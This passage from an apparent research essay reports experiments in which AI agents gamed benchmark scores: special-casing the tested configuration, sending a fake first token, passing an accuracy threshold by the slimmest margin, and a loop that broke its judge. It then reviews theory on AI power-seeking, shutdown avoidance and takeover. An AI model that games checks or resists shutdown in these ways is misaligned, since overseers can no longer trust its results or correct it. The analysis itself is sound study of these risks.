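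Programmers call this a (1+1) evolutionary loop, because one current version competes with one new version. It is an improver in the exact sense, because it switches only to a kernel with a strictly higher measured score and stops after 10 to 15 rounds, without evidence about kernels that nobody wrote. When Gallego re-measured unchanged kernels on four tasks, the score varied by less than 1 percent on three tasks but by about 10 percent on the fourth, where a small measured improvement could be noise.

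Nobody asked the models to exploit the test, and they saw no measurements from the held-out configuration. Of 65 completed runs, 53 produced a win, meaning a kernel at least 5 percent faster than the starting one on the scored configurations. In 37 of these wins, the kernel was also at least 5 percent faster on the held-out configuration. The other 16, or 30 percent, failed to transfer. If the wins were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for that share would be about 20 to 44 percent.

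### Gamed, overfit and benign failures

Gallego sorted the failures by cause. The table gives an example of each, with speeds relative to the starting kernel.

| Cause | Wins | Example | Scored configurations | Held-out configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed: tuned for the tested case, slow elsewhere | 9 | Opus 4.7, a step in a cryptographic proof | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| Gamed: wrong answers in an untested case | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, a lookup proof | 36.5× | Wrong answer |
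| Overfit to the test data | 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, sorting points into buckets | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| Benign: no room to run faster | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, a number transform | 1.40× | 1.01× |

In the first example, a parameter $d$ equals 2 in every scored configuration and 3 in the held-out one. In the fourth round, Opus added a fast path for $d = 2$, which it called "the benchmark case", and left the general path slow. The instructions forbade writing configuration values into the kernel as constants. The fast path didn't break this rule, because the kernel read $d$ at run time and then branched on its value.

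Another of the nine has no such branch. Opus rewrote a multiplication routine that each thread runs three times in the scored configurations and fifteen times in the held-out one. In the held-out configuration, the heavier use exhausted the processor's fastest storage and slowed the kernel to 0.34 times its original speed. Opus never mentioned that configuration in its written reasoning.

"Gamed" in Gallego's sense doesn't imply a plan to cheat. Gemini's lookup kernel failed because of a slightly wrong constant in code that no scored configuration ran, which looks like an ordinary bug. GPT-5.5 wrote the same code correctly, and its kernel was 46 times as fast on the scored configurations and 27 times as fast on the held-out one. The loop promoted both kernels without checking that code.

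The overfit kernels don't check for a particular configuration. Gemini's bucket sorter relied on points being spread evenly, and it slowed down when about 38 percent of the held-out points fell into one bucket. In the benign cases, the starting kernel already ran close to the hardware's limit on the held-out configuration, so a better kernel could gain little there.

The 30 percent figure also leaves out some gaming. Three task descriptions accidentally revealed the held-out configuration, and four winning kernels included code written specially for it. Those kernels passed, so Gallego counted them as transfers. Adding them to the eleven gamed failures gives 15 of 53 wins. Gallego then ran these three tasks again with and without the disclosure. Four kernels had special code for the held-out configuration when it was disclosed, compared with one when it wasn't. That one kernel's special code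 was for a size that is standard in published cryptography, and the kernel was tuned for the other sizes too. Removing the disclosure barely changed the overall pass rate, from 7 of 9 to 8 of 9, but one of GPT-5.5's kernels went from 2.31 times the starting speed on the held-out configuration to 0.68 times.

The grades are somewhat uncertain. An AI auditor assigned them and Gallego reviewed them. A second AI grader that hadn't seen them agreed on 15 of 21 cases, and on 18 of 21 when choosing only between gamed and benign. Each model also attempted each task only once. When Gallego repeated three of Opus's runs, the kernel with the $d = 2$ path failed again by almost the same amount but for a different reason, and the win with the multiplication routine didn't recur.

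The proxy doesn't seem to fail only at extreme scores. Among the cryptography tasks, the median speedup on the scored configurations was 2.1 times for improvements that failed to transfer and 3.3 times for those that transferred. Tasks differ in how much room they leave for improvement, so this doesn't show that higher scores are more reliable. But a kernel that gained only 9 percent also failed by gaming the score. The score was unreliable because it left out some configurations, and even a modest search could exploit that.

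### How little feedback is enough

Gallego also proved that a search can inflate a score using only answers to "which of these two scored higher?" Suppose a test has $N$ cases, drawn at random from $m$ equally common types, and a program can recognize a case's type and do better or worse on it by $\sigma$. The searcher pairs up the types and asks, for each pair, whether a program that does better on the first type and worse on the second outscores a neutral program. From the answer, the searcher learns which type is more common in this particular test. The final program does better on the more common type in every pair and worse on the other.

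Across all possible cases, this program is exactly as good as the neutral one. On the test, its expected advantage is at least

$$\frac{\sigma}{8}\sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}$$

provided that $m$ is even and no more than a quarter of $N$. With 48 cases of 12 types, six comparisons suffice. In simulations the average advantage was about $0.28\sigma$, which can be as much as 14 points on a 100-point scale.

The proof uses a fixed neutral program for every comparison, but the kernel loop compares each proposal with the current version, so the proof doesn't describe the loop exactly. However, the models in the loop had more information, because they saw the speed in every scored configuration.

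### A speed score next to an accuracy threshold

The kernel loop treated correctness as a strict requirement. *InferenceBench* (2026) uses a looser one, combining a score to maximize with a constraint to satisfice. It gave 15 AI agent setups two hours and one graphics processor to make a language model run faster. Each setup had three attempts at each of four speed goals, for 180 runs. Speed had no upper limit, while accuracy only had to reach 95 percent of the original model's result on 500 multiple-choice questions. Above that threshold, another correct answer adds nothing to the score, so an agent can trade accuracy for speed until it reaches the threshold.

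In one run, GPT-5.3 Codex submitted a system that reported 118 million tokens (word fragments) per second, which is physically impossible on that hardware. The original model had answered 128 questions correctly, so the threshold was 121.6. The submitted system got 122, the lowest whole number that passes. The final check used a separate random draw of questions, so the exact score was probably partly due to luck and doesn't prove that the agent gave up as much accuracy as the threshold allowed.

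In a separate check for cheating, an AI judge flagged 11 of the system's 180 runs, and 117 runs passed both checks. People reviewed 50 runs and found that the judge had made no false accusations and had missed one violation.

Two other flagged runs aimed to shorten the wait for the first piece of an answer to a long prompt. Their systems sent a single space before they began processing the prompt, then sent the real answer later. The trick didn't affect that answer's accuracy, so the answer could pass the accuracy check legitimately and the check wouldn't catch the trick.

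The agents were far from maximizing speed. The median run tried one set of non-default settings, and 58 percent of runs passed both checks after trying at most one. The best agent averaged 8.08 times the baseline speed, while a standard automated search over documented settings, such as batch sizes and memory limits, reached 11.53 times. But the search could change only those settings, while the agents could write any code, including code that sends a fake first token. The amount of gaming therefore depends partly on the available options, and a weak search over a large set of options may find tricks that a stronger search over a small set can't.

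### Which gains carried over

Changes to the prompts, tools and code around a language model can also improve an agent. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) compared three methods for making such changes to an agent running on GPT-5.5. Each method had 200 trial runs to improve the agent on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. The researchers then tested the agent on those tasks plus 10 new ones, and allowed another 200 trial runs on all 22.

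| Method | First 12 tasks | All 22, before the second round | All 22, after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 62.5% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| Meta Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

GEPA rewrites prompts and keeps candidates that improve measured performance. Its prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first round, mostly by adding lessons named after particular tasks. Wang and colleagues treat this as overfitting, and nothing suggests the agent cheated. Meta Harness instead made general repairs, such as better detection of when a command has finished, and these helped on new tasks.

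Each agent attempted each task only twice, so the differences are small in absolute terms. GEPA fell below the unoptimized agent by one success, with 24 against 25 out of 44 attempts. Calculated from the percentages, the successes on the ten new tasks alone were 7 of 20 attempts for GEPA, 10 for the unoptimized agent, 13 for RELAI-VCL and 14 for Meta Harness. RELAI-VCL's lead before the second round therefore came from the tasks it had already practiced. The researchers work at RELAI, which makes RELAI-VCL.

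RELAI-VCL rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already do, even if the total score rises. Wang and colleagues suggest that this filters out narrow shortcuts, but they offer this as an interpretation, not a general law. In the kernel experiment, a rule against any loss would have rejected one of Opus's kernels, which the loop promoted for its gain on the smallest of three scored grid sizes even though it was 4 percent slower on the other two. The rule would still have accepted the $d = 2$ path, because no scored configuration could reveal the harm.

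*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a search that improved its score because of a fault in the scoring. The paper covers several months of running automated loops that rewrite prompts for contract review and code assessment, often with a language model as the grader. One early loop was meant to bring an AI judge's ratings of code closer to reference ratings on a five-point scale. It replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The scoring program could then no longer read the judge's replies and silently recorded a 3 for everything. Since 3 was close to the average reference rating, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop promoted the broken prompt.

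Another loop learned to fill an agent's explanations with terms the judge favored. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the agent became no better at finding defects. A third prompt matched the reference ratings 80 percent of the time on the 15 code directories used to tune it, but only 51.9 percent on all 54.

Some gains were apparently real. On a suite of 100 contracts, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for improvement and by 10.5 points on the 19 held back. Wahi regards this as the only result in the report that supports a claim of generalization. But 10.5 points is only two contracts, and rerunning an unchanged suite could shift the result by one contract. Requiring the code judge to give an explanation before its rating raised exact agreement with the reference ratings from 42.6 to 51.9 percent, or from 23 directories to 28. The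 original prompt had already reached 25, though, and a model supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the 54 directories. Wahi used a single model family and released no data, so the report is better evidence that these failures happen than of how often they happen.

### Varying only the stopping rule

The experiments show that, at the current scale, a search that only improves a score can game a proxy. They provide much less evidence on whether a stronger search games more. The theory of extreme selection concerns pressure far beyond fifteen rounds of revision. *InferenceBench* comes closest to testing this, because it gave three older Claude models between one and eight hours. For the two stronger models, average speed peaked at two hours and then slipped, partly because more runs failed or were flagged for cheating. But extra time also gives an agent more chances to break a working system.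 The prompt also affected how often runs were flagged. When the researchers removed the list of suggested techniques, the judge flagged 6 of Opus 4.7's 12 runs, with no increase in the time allowed.

No one tested whether a threshold on the main score would have prevented the gaming. *InferenceBench* varied its accuracy threshold only by rescoring finished runs, which can't show what the agents would have done under a different threshold.

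Researchers could test this directly by running Gallego's loop for 60 rounds on each task and saving every kernel it promotes. The early rounds don't depend on when the loop will stop, so every stopping rule can be applied to the same run. One rule might stop at the first kernel 1.5 times as fast as the original, another at 3 times, another after 10 rounds, and the last after all 60. The prompts shouldn't mention any of these rules, since a language model told its target may behave differently or go past it.

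The researchers would then measure every selected kernel on several held-out configurations, and graders who don't know which rule chose it would look for gaming. They need both results because a threshold could reduce gaming by accepting kernels that are hardly faster. The search could also reach the threshold too late to prevent gaming. Opus added its $d = 2$ path in the fourth round, so a threshold would have kept that path out only if an earlier kernel had met the threshold.

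This test can't include a maximizer, because nobody can score every possible kernel. To make the comparison possible, each model could write 500 kernels per task in advance, without feedback. Three programs would then choose from the same fixed set. The first would take the highest-scoring kernel of the 500, the second the best of the first ten, and the third the first kernel to reach a threshold.

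The study would need to be larger than Gallego's. If each rule has separate runs, reliably distinguishing a 30 percent failure rate from a 15 percent one takes about 120 wins per rule. Comparing cuts through the same runs might take fewer wins.

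## Whether instrumental convergence needs a maximizer

In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that most highly capable AI systems would share a few drives, such as to keep running, to keep their goals unchanged and to gather resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 and combined it with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* discusses one of Bostrom's examples, a system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It would calculate more digits if it kept running, controlled more computers and stopped people from interfering. The same steps would help a system whose only goal is to make paperclips, so it seems possible to predict some of what such systems would do without knowing their goals.

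Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's thesis conflates two claims. *Goal realization* is the claim that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. *Goal pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Bostrom infers goal pursuit from goal realization, but Thorstad thinks the inference needs an argument. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if it were easy to get away with, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. Gallow makes a similar point about effort. Being a billionaire would help Gallow in many ways, but becoming one would take more time than the money is worth.

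Even goal pursuit is too weak to support the conclusion that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad thinks that conclusion requires *catastrophic goal pursuit*, the claim that many agents would seek so much power that their success would be an existential catastrophe. For example, most people try to earn some money, but few rob banks and almost nobody tries to take over the world.

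### Where maximizing enters

Goal pursuit is easier to infer from goal realization if the agent has a single goal and always takes the best option. Suppose an AI system's only goal is to get a parcel delivered on time, and its ordinary plan has a 99 percent chance of success. If it first breaks into another company's computers to read their traffic data, the chance rises to 99.5 percent. A maximizer breaks in, unless its objective counts the break-in as a cost. A satisficer that accepts any plan with at least a 95 percent chance may choose either plan. When an objective is either met or missed, like this one, more resources might always raise the chance of success a little, so the maximizer may never have enough.

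But a maximizer doesn't always seek power. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Improving its own mind or hoarding resources would delay the milk, so the best plan is to go to the store. Whether a maximizer pursues such means depends on what it would have to give up to get them and what else it could do.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks how much we can predict about an agent if all we know about its goals is that it maximizes expected utility. Tarsney calls this a substantive assumption and doubts the usual argument for it, which is that agents that don't maximize expected utility would be open to exploitation. In Tarsney's model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of finitely many outcomes. At each point, the agent can bring about some set of *lotteries*,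 or probability distributions over the outcomes, and it has more power when this set is larger. Its utilities are random, meaning we have no reason to expect it to favor one outcome over another and can't rule out any pattern of preferences except complete indifference.

Suppose the agent must choose between position X and position Y. If X offers every lottery that Y offers and some others, a random maximizer is more likely to choose X than Y. If X also lets the agent take any lottery from Y and move a little probability from any outcome to any other, the agent will choose X with probability 1. Tarsney proves weaker results for cases where X contains only a relabeled copy of what Y offers, such as the same odds over different outcomes.

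The proof of the probability-1 result depends on maximizing. At X, the agent can always get a slightly better lottery than the best one at Y by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. A maximizer therefore strictly prefers X and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there. A satisficer that can already meet its threshold at Y has no reason to take that risk.

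Tarsney applies these results to survival. A dead agent can't influence anything, and a living one could presumably bring about the same outcomes by doing nothing, so survival offers at least as many lotteries as death. Free information also never takes lotteries away, because the agent can ignore it.

The predictions don't cover cases where neither position contains a copy of the other. Suppose there are four outcomes and an agent can choose between two branches. On the "veto" branch, it can rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. On the "boost" branch, it can give one outcome a probability of one half and leave the others at one sixth each. An agent that likes every outcome except one prefers the veto, which guarantees an outcome it likes, while the boost gives it a five-in-six chance. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the boost, which gives it a chance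 of one half instead of one third. Tarsney generalizes this example to prove that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random maximizer will favor. To make that prediction, we would need to know something about the agent's goals, such as how easy it is to please.

This matters less if an agent could gain nearly absolute power. An agent that can bring about any outcome can get the one it likes best, so no position is better for any maximizer. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is more predictive if future AI systems have a good chance of gaining such power. It may predict little if they have many rivals and seeking power is risky and closes off other options.

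### From optimal policies to retargetable rules

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, had studied the same question in a *Markov decision process*. This is a model in which an agent moves between states, its next state depends only on its current state and action, and it collects a reward in each state. They measured an agent's power in state $s$ by how well it could do, on average, across many reward functions:

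$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, E_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $R$ is a randomly drawn reward function and $V^*_R$ is the total reward the best policy would collect starting from $s$. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. If every state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an agent that is shut down forever has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

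Turner and colleagues asked what is optimal for "most" reward functions. For any reward function, they considered every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. If an agent maximizes its long-run average reward and can settle in any of several states, then for each of those states, at least as many shuffles make it optimal to settle elsewhere as make it optimal to settle there. Shutdown is often a single state that the agent can't leave, so they concluded that such agents tend to avoid it.

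Turner and colleagues also stated several limits. They gave every shuffle equal weight, although designers try to choose good reward functions, which makes some shuffles more likely than others. They conjectured but didn't prove that optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. In one of their examples, moving to a state with more POWER is a detour for most reward functions.

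All of this applies only to optimal policies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops that requirement. It uses the example of Pac-Man, simplified to three outcomes. The agent can go left and be killed by a ghost, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Let $A$ contain only death and let $B$ contain the two fruits. Let $\theta$ be the agent's goal parameters, here the utilities of the three outcomes, and let $p(A \mid \theta)$ be the probability that the outcome is in $A$.

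A decision rule is *retargetable* from $A$ to $B$ if there is a permutation $\phi$ of the parameters such that, for every $\theta$,

$$p(A \mid \theta) > p(B \mid \theta) \;\Rightarrow\; p(A \mid \phi \cdot \theta) < p(B \mid \phi \cdot \theta)$$

If a maximizer gives death the highest utility, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry gives the cherry the highest utility, so the agent goes right. Swapping the utilities of death and the apple also works. The two swaps never turn different death-favoring settings into the same fruit-favoring one, so at least twice as many settings favor a fruit as favor death. Turner and Tadepalli prove in general that if there are $n$ such permutations, at least $n$ times as many settings favor $B$ as favor $A$.

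The result covers many rules besides maximizing:

- minimizing expected utility;
- *Boltzmann* choice, in which an option's probability grows exponentially with its expected utility;
- drawing $k$ options at random and taking the best;
- satisficing, with an even choice among all options that reach the threshold;
- quantilizing, if the base distribution is uniform.

An example of a rule that isn't retargetable is one they call "stubborn", which always chooses death whatever the utilities are.

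### Six ways to score three outcomes

Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders, and death gets each utility in two of them. The table gives the probability of survival for several rules. The figures for the maximizer, the minimizer and the satisficer with a threshold of 3 come from Turner and Tadepalli's tables, and the others follow from the definitions.

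| Rule | Death scores 0 | Death scores 5 | Death scores 10 | Orders that favor survival / tie / favor death | Average survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 / 0 / 2 | 2/3 |
| Minimizer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 / 0 / 2 | 2/3 |
| Satisficer, threshold 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 / 4 / 0 | 2/3 |
| Satisficer, threshold 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 6 / 0 / 0 | 2/3 |
| Best of 2 random draws | 8/9 | 2/3 | 4/9 | 4 / 0 / 2 | 2/3 |
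| Quantilizer, top half of a uniform base | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 4 / 0 / 2 | 2/3 |
| Stubborn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 / 6 | 0 |

The satisficer with a threshold of 3 favors survival only when death scores 0. In the other four orders, death and one fruit both reach the threshold, so the agent is as likely to die as to survive. Turner and Tadepalli write in their caption that every rule they tabulate, including this one, strictly favors survival in two-thirds of the orders, but their satisficing figures show this in only two of the six. The theorem still holds because it compares the orders in which the agent favors survival with those in which it favors death, and this satisficer never favors death.

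With a threshold of 8, the satisficer behaves exactly like the maximizer, because only the outcome that scores 10 passes. With a threshold of 0, every outcome passes, so the satisficer ignores its goal. It then favors survival in all six orders, more consistently than the maximizer does.

The averages agree because of a symmetry. Suppose a rule looks only at the utilities, not at which outcomes they belong to. Say that it picks the best outcome with probability $p_1$, the middle one with probability $p_2$ and the worst with probability $p_3$. Death holds each of these ranks in two of the six orders, so the average probability of death is

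$$\frac{2p_1 + 2p_2 + 2p_3}{6} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The three probabilities add up to 1 under any rule, so how hard the agent optimizes doesn't change how often it survives on average. With nine fruits instead of two, an agent following any such rule would survive nine times out of ten on average. The tendency to survive comes from the number of outcomes that require survival. Optimizing only changes which goals lead to death. In the two-fruit case, the maximizer dies exactly when it prefers death to every other outcome, while the satisficer with a threshold of 0 dies a third of the time under any goal.

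### What the count takes for granted

Under the rules in the table, the agent chooses an outcome and then brings it about. An agent that chooses its actions at random might never reach any of those outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random.

In another video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down a ladder. A rule retargetable over actions tends to select one of the other four actions, so the player tends to die. A rule retargetable over final outcomes tends to select climbing down, because the player can reach more outcomes if it stays alive.

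The agent therefore needs to be competent. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, can't explore well enough to leave the game's first room, so no change to the rewards can make it seek anything outside. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms could finish with a key from the first room or leave to get a sword. If it stays because the key is worth more, swapping the two rewards makes it leave for the sword. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better training methods will generally be easier to retarget, because people want methods that can train agents for many different tasks.

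The theorem about expected utility also requires the choice to depend only on expected utility. A satisficer that examines its options in a fixed order and takes the first acceptable one doesn't meet this condition, since two options with the same utility can have different chances of being chosen. Neither does a satisficer that prefers the status quo. Suppose it accepts the result of doing nothing if that reaches the threshold, and otherwise picks evenly among the acceptable alternatives. If doing nothing leads to death and the threshold is 3, the agent dies in the four utility orderings where death scores 5 or 10 and survives in the other two, so its average chance of survival is 1/3 instead of 2/3. The rule isn't retargetable from death to the fruits, because any retargetable rule would favor survival in at least as many orderings as it favored death.

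This escape depends on the threshold. If the threshold is 8, death is acceptable only when it scores 10, and the agent again behaves just like the maximizer. It also depends on what counts as the status quo. If the status quo is that the system keeps running, a preference for it favors survival. To make a system accept shutdown, designers would have to define the status quo as whatever happens if the system doesn't intervene, even if people are about to switch it off. But people mostly give a system tasks that won't get done if it does nothing, so the status quo will usually fall short of the threshold during a task. The preference might then help mainly after the task is finished.

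The result for the quantilizer likewise depends on a uniform base distribution. If the base instead gives death a probability of 98 percent and each fruit 1 percent, a quantilizer that draws from the top tenth survives 10 percent of the time on average.

The count also leaves out any penalty for reaching the fruit. Suppose the agent loses 6 points for reaching either one. The maximizer then survives only when death scores 0, in two orders out of six. The satisficer with a threshold of 3 survives half the time on average, because it sometimes accepts a fruit worth 10 − 6 = 4 when death is worth 5. In this case, the maximizer is less likely to seek power than the satisficer, because it turns down power when the penalty exceeds the gain.

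### From shuffled goals to actual agents

The number of outcomes that require survival depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. Each state is a harmless activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems of Turner and colleagues imply that entering it is optimal for most shuffles of any reward function. The same happens in the Pac-Man example if we replace death with eight dream states. Only two of the ten outcomes are then fruits, so every rule that depends only on utilities selects a fruit one time in five on average.

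Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two options. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then developers could avoid the danger by telling agents about Dreamland. Or they can say that a clever agent would see that the dream states are all much the same, but then we can't predict what the agent will do from the number of states. A defender could reply that developers will probably train AI systems to care about the outside world, so those systems would find all of Dreamland equally useless. That seems plausible, but it is a claim about which goals AI systems are likely to have and needs evidence from training.

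Thorstad also objects that we learn little about an agent by shuffling its values. Suppose Thorstad can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Three-quarters of the ways to shuffle these numbers make a crime the best option. It doesn't follow that Thorstad is lucky not to be a criminal, because upbringing and moral learning didn't assign the values at random. Training doesn't assign an AI system's values at random either.

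Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this, agreeing that designers have information about which rewards to choose but arguing that it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney reconstructs an argument about developers' confidence, without claiming that real AI systems will have random goals. If capable agents tend to seek power by default and alignment is hard, developers shouldn't be extremely confident that they have trained the tendency out of a system before they deploy it. A 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be enough to worry about.

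Thorstad is more optimistic about training. When asked to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, GPT-4o said that it wouldn't give everyone tumors to speed up the research. Thorstad takes this as evidence that language models understand more about what people want than writers assume in the usual examples of misspecified goals. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, had already replied to this kind of argument by pointing out that an AI might know exactly what people want and still not pursue it. GPT-4o's answer to a hypothetical question is also weak evidence of how a system would act if it could run the experiment.

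### What maximizers do with random desires

Gallow tests the thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, that has random desires and always chooses the act with the highest expected utility. In a one-off choice between any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, provided that we can't infer how much Sia likes one possible world from how much it likes another. This holds even if the acts are accepting shutdown and resisting it. So a maximizer with random desires may show no convergence when its choice doesn't lead to further choices.

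With three or more acts, Sia tends to prefer those that leave less to chance, at least if the strengths of the desires follow a normal distribution. Let $P_A(W)$ be the probability of world $W$ if Sia performs act $A$, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of how much Sia likes each world. From our point of view, the standard deviation of Sia's expected utility for $A$ is

$$\sigma \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

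This equals $\sigma$ for an act whose result is certain and $\sigma/10$ for an act that makes 100 worlds equally likely. When an act has many possible results, the good and bad ones mostly cancel out, so its expected utility is usually close to average. An act whose result is certain is therefore more likely to be either the best or the worst of several options.

This bias doesn't clearly favor power. Gallow notes that if Sia improves its own mind, it may be unable to predict what it will do afterwards, which leaves more to chance. Keeping a highly disruptive agent alive might also leave more to chance than killing it. The bias is also limited. Even the act that leaves the most to chance has at least a $1/2^{n-1}$ chance of being chosen from $n$ acts, or 25 percent when there are three. In the worst case, its expected utility is almost exactly average, so it is chosen whenever all the other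 acts fall below average.

Gallow finds two more biases, one towards keeping the same desires and one towards acts that allow more choices later. The Pac-Man example has the same structure as the second, since going right allows a later choice between two fruits. But Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources, and says that having more choices later isn't the same as having more power in the ordinary sense. Gallow also argues, according to Thorstad, that disempowering humans could leave an AI with fewer options because it would have fewer agents to interact with.

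Gallow and Tarsney reach different conclusions about survival partly because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney assumes that a living agent can get the same lottery as a dead one by doing nothing. Gallow lets Sia care about what it does as well as the results, so being alive and idle can be a different outcome from being dead, and Sia might prefer either. Tarsney discusses the related case of agents with an intrinsic aversion to seeking power, which could be counterexamples to any rule that is supposed to hold with certainty. But if we know nothing about an agent's desires, an intrinsic attraction to power is just as likely as an aversion, so Tarsney thinks weaker claims about tendencies may still hold.

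### Turner's change of mind

In the May 2022 dissertation, Turner concluded from the theorems that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. Turner also put the chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70 percent, but didn't base that estimate on the theorems alone.

Turner later came to believe that optimal policies are a misleading way to think about alignment and that common worries about utility maximization are subtly mistaken. A footnote in the paper with Tadepalli already gives part of the reason. During training, reward changes a network's weights in ways that make some behavior more likely, but the trained network needn't try to get reward. A theorem about the optimal policy for a reward function may therefore not describe the system that training with that reward produces. Turner still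 liked the mathematics and thought the work on retargetability had a better chance of applying to real training. By September 2024, Turner had become less pessimistic about the technical problem of alignment.

The definition of retargetability can in principle apply to training itself. Here $\theta$ is the reward settings, and $p(A \mid \theta)$ is the chance that training produces a system that ends up in $A$. Researchers could train agents in a simulated world, swap the rewards for different outcomes, and see whether the agents' behavior changes to match. If it does, the counting result applies whether or not training produces maximizers. But the experiment would not show which rewards developers would choose.

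### How much power

None of the theorems establishes catastrophic goal pursuit. Pac-Man stays alive to reach a fruit, but nothing in the example gives it a reason to take over the maze. Thorstad likewise objects to the step from avoiding shutdown to disempowering humanity. An agent might resist shutdown without seeking more control than that requires, and an agent that seeks power in the formal sense could use it to save whales.

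Agents can also have power without taking it from each other. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings and are so deferential that any of them could persuade the group to choose something else, so each has absolute power over the order. When agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power limits another's, but Tarsney leaves open when this would lead an AI to disempower people.

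Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to nation-states. A state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, partly because it may care at least a little about the people in them. AI systems might likewise seek power, but not to the point of seeking human extinction. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises a more basic problem with Bostrom's argument, which needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal.

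A maximizer that cares a little about people may still harm them if it gains enough by doing so. Thorstad calls this *rapid swamping*. Suppose an agent loses 1,000 points for disempowering humanity and gains a point for every unit of resources it controls. It can get 300 units peacefully or 5,000 by taking over. A maximizer takes over, since 5,000 − 1,000 = 4,000 is more than 300. If the points from resources were capped at 500, the takeover would score −500, and the maximizer would choose the peaceful plan. A satisficer with no cap and a threshold of 100 could accept either plan, because both score above 100. It takes over half the time if it chooses between them with equal probability, and never if it considers the peaceful plan first.

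## Whether satisficers turn into maximizers

Armstrong's 2011 post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* argues that a satisficer may not keep the ability to stop that makes it seem safer than a maximizer if it can rewrite its own code. The satisficer in the post accepts any policy whose expected utility reaches its threshold.

1. An agent that maximizes $U$ can expect at least as much $U$ as the same agent would get by satisficing.
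2. So if a satisficer has some strategy that reaches its threshold, it could also reach the threshold by turning itself into a maximizer.
3. If the strategy is complicated and the rewrite is simple, the rewrite is the easier way.
4. Therefore, unless the designers have very carefully banned every version of this move, people should assume that a satisficer is as likely to be dangerous as a maximizer.

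The first step is an inequality between two expectations:

$$E[U \mid \text{the agent maximizes } U] \;\ge\; E[U \mid \text{the agent satisfices } U]$$

Unlike a maximizer, a satisficer does not always make the decision with the highest expected utility. One commenter objected that a satisficer might prefer to avoid risky bets. Armstrong replied that turning down a bet with higher expected utility makes an agent worse at getting expected utility.

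The post allows one exception, where other agents penalize maximizers for being maximizers. Armstrong calls this a special case, but it could be common. People running a powerful AI system would have good reason to shut it down if they caught it rewriting itself as a maximizer, and a satisficer that expected this would have to weigh the risk of shutdown against the benefits of the rewrite.

The inequality also assumes that calculation takes no time. An exact solver with a deadline can do worse than a heuristic, as CPLEX did on most of the routing problems it couldn't finish in an hour. No real program can compare every policy open to a capable agent, so a satisficer that "becomes a maximizer" would in practice become a system that searches harder. Such a system might be dangerous, but the inequality doesn't guarantee that it would score higher.

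Step 3 relies on ease, which isn't part of rule (b). Ease matters only if the designers made it a tie-breaker, or if the agent looks at easy policies first and takes the first one that passes. Either seems plausible, since computing time costs money. The rewrite might also be very simple. Arbital points out that a designer can add a step that takes the highest-ranking solution as easily as one that takes a random high-ranking solution.

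### A contestant who has to turn down nine paperclips

A commenter called BruceyB described a case in which a satisficer has to change. Sally has a threshold of 9 paperclips and is about to appear on a game show. The host tosses a coin. If Sally loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, he offers her 10. She knows all of this beforehand.

She also knows that as a satisficer she would take the 9, because 9 meets her threshold. Her prospects before the toss are therefore

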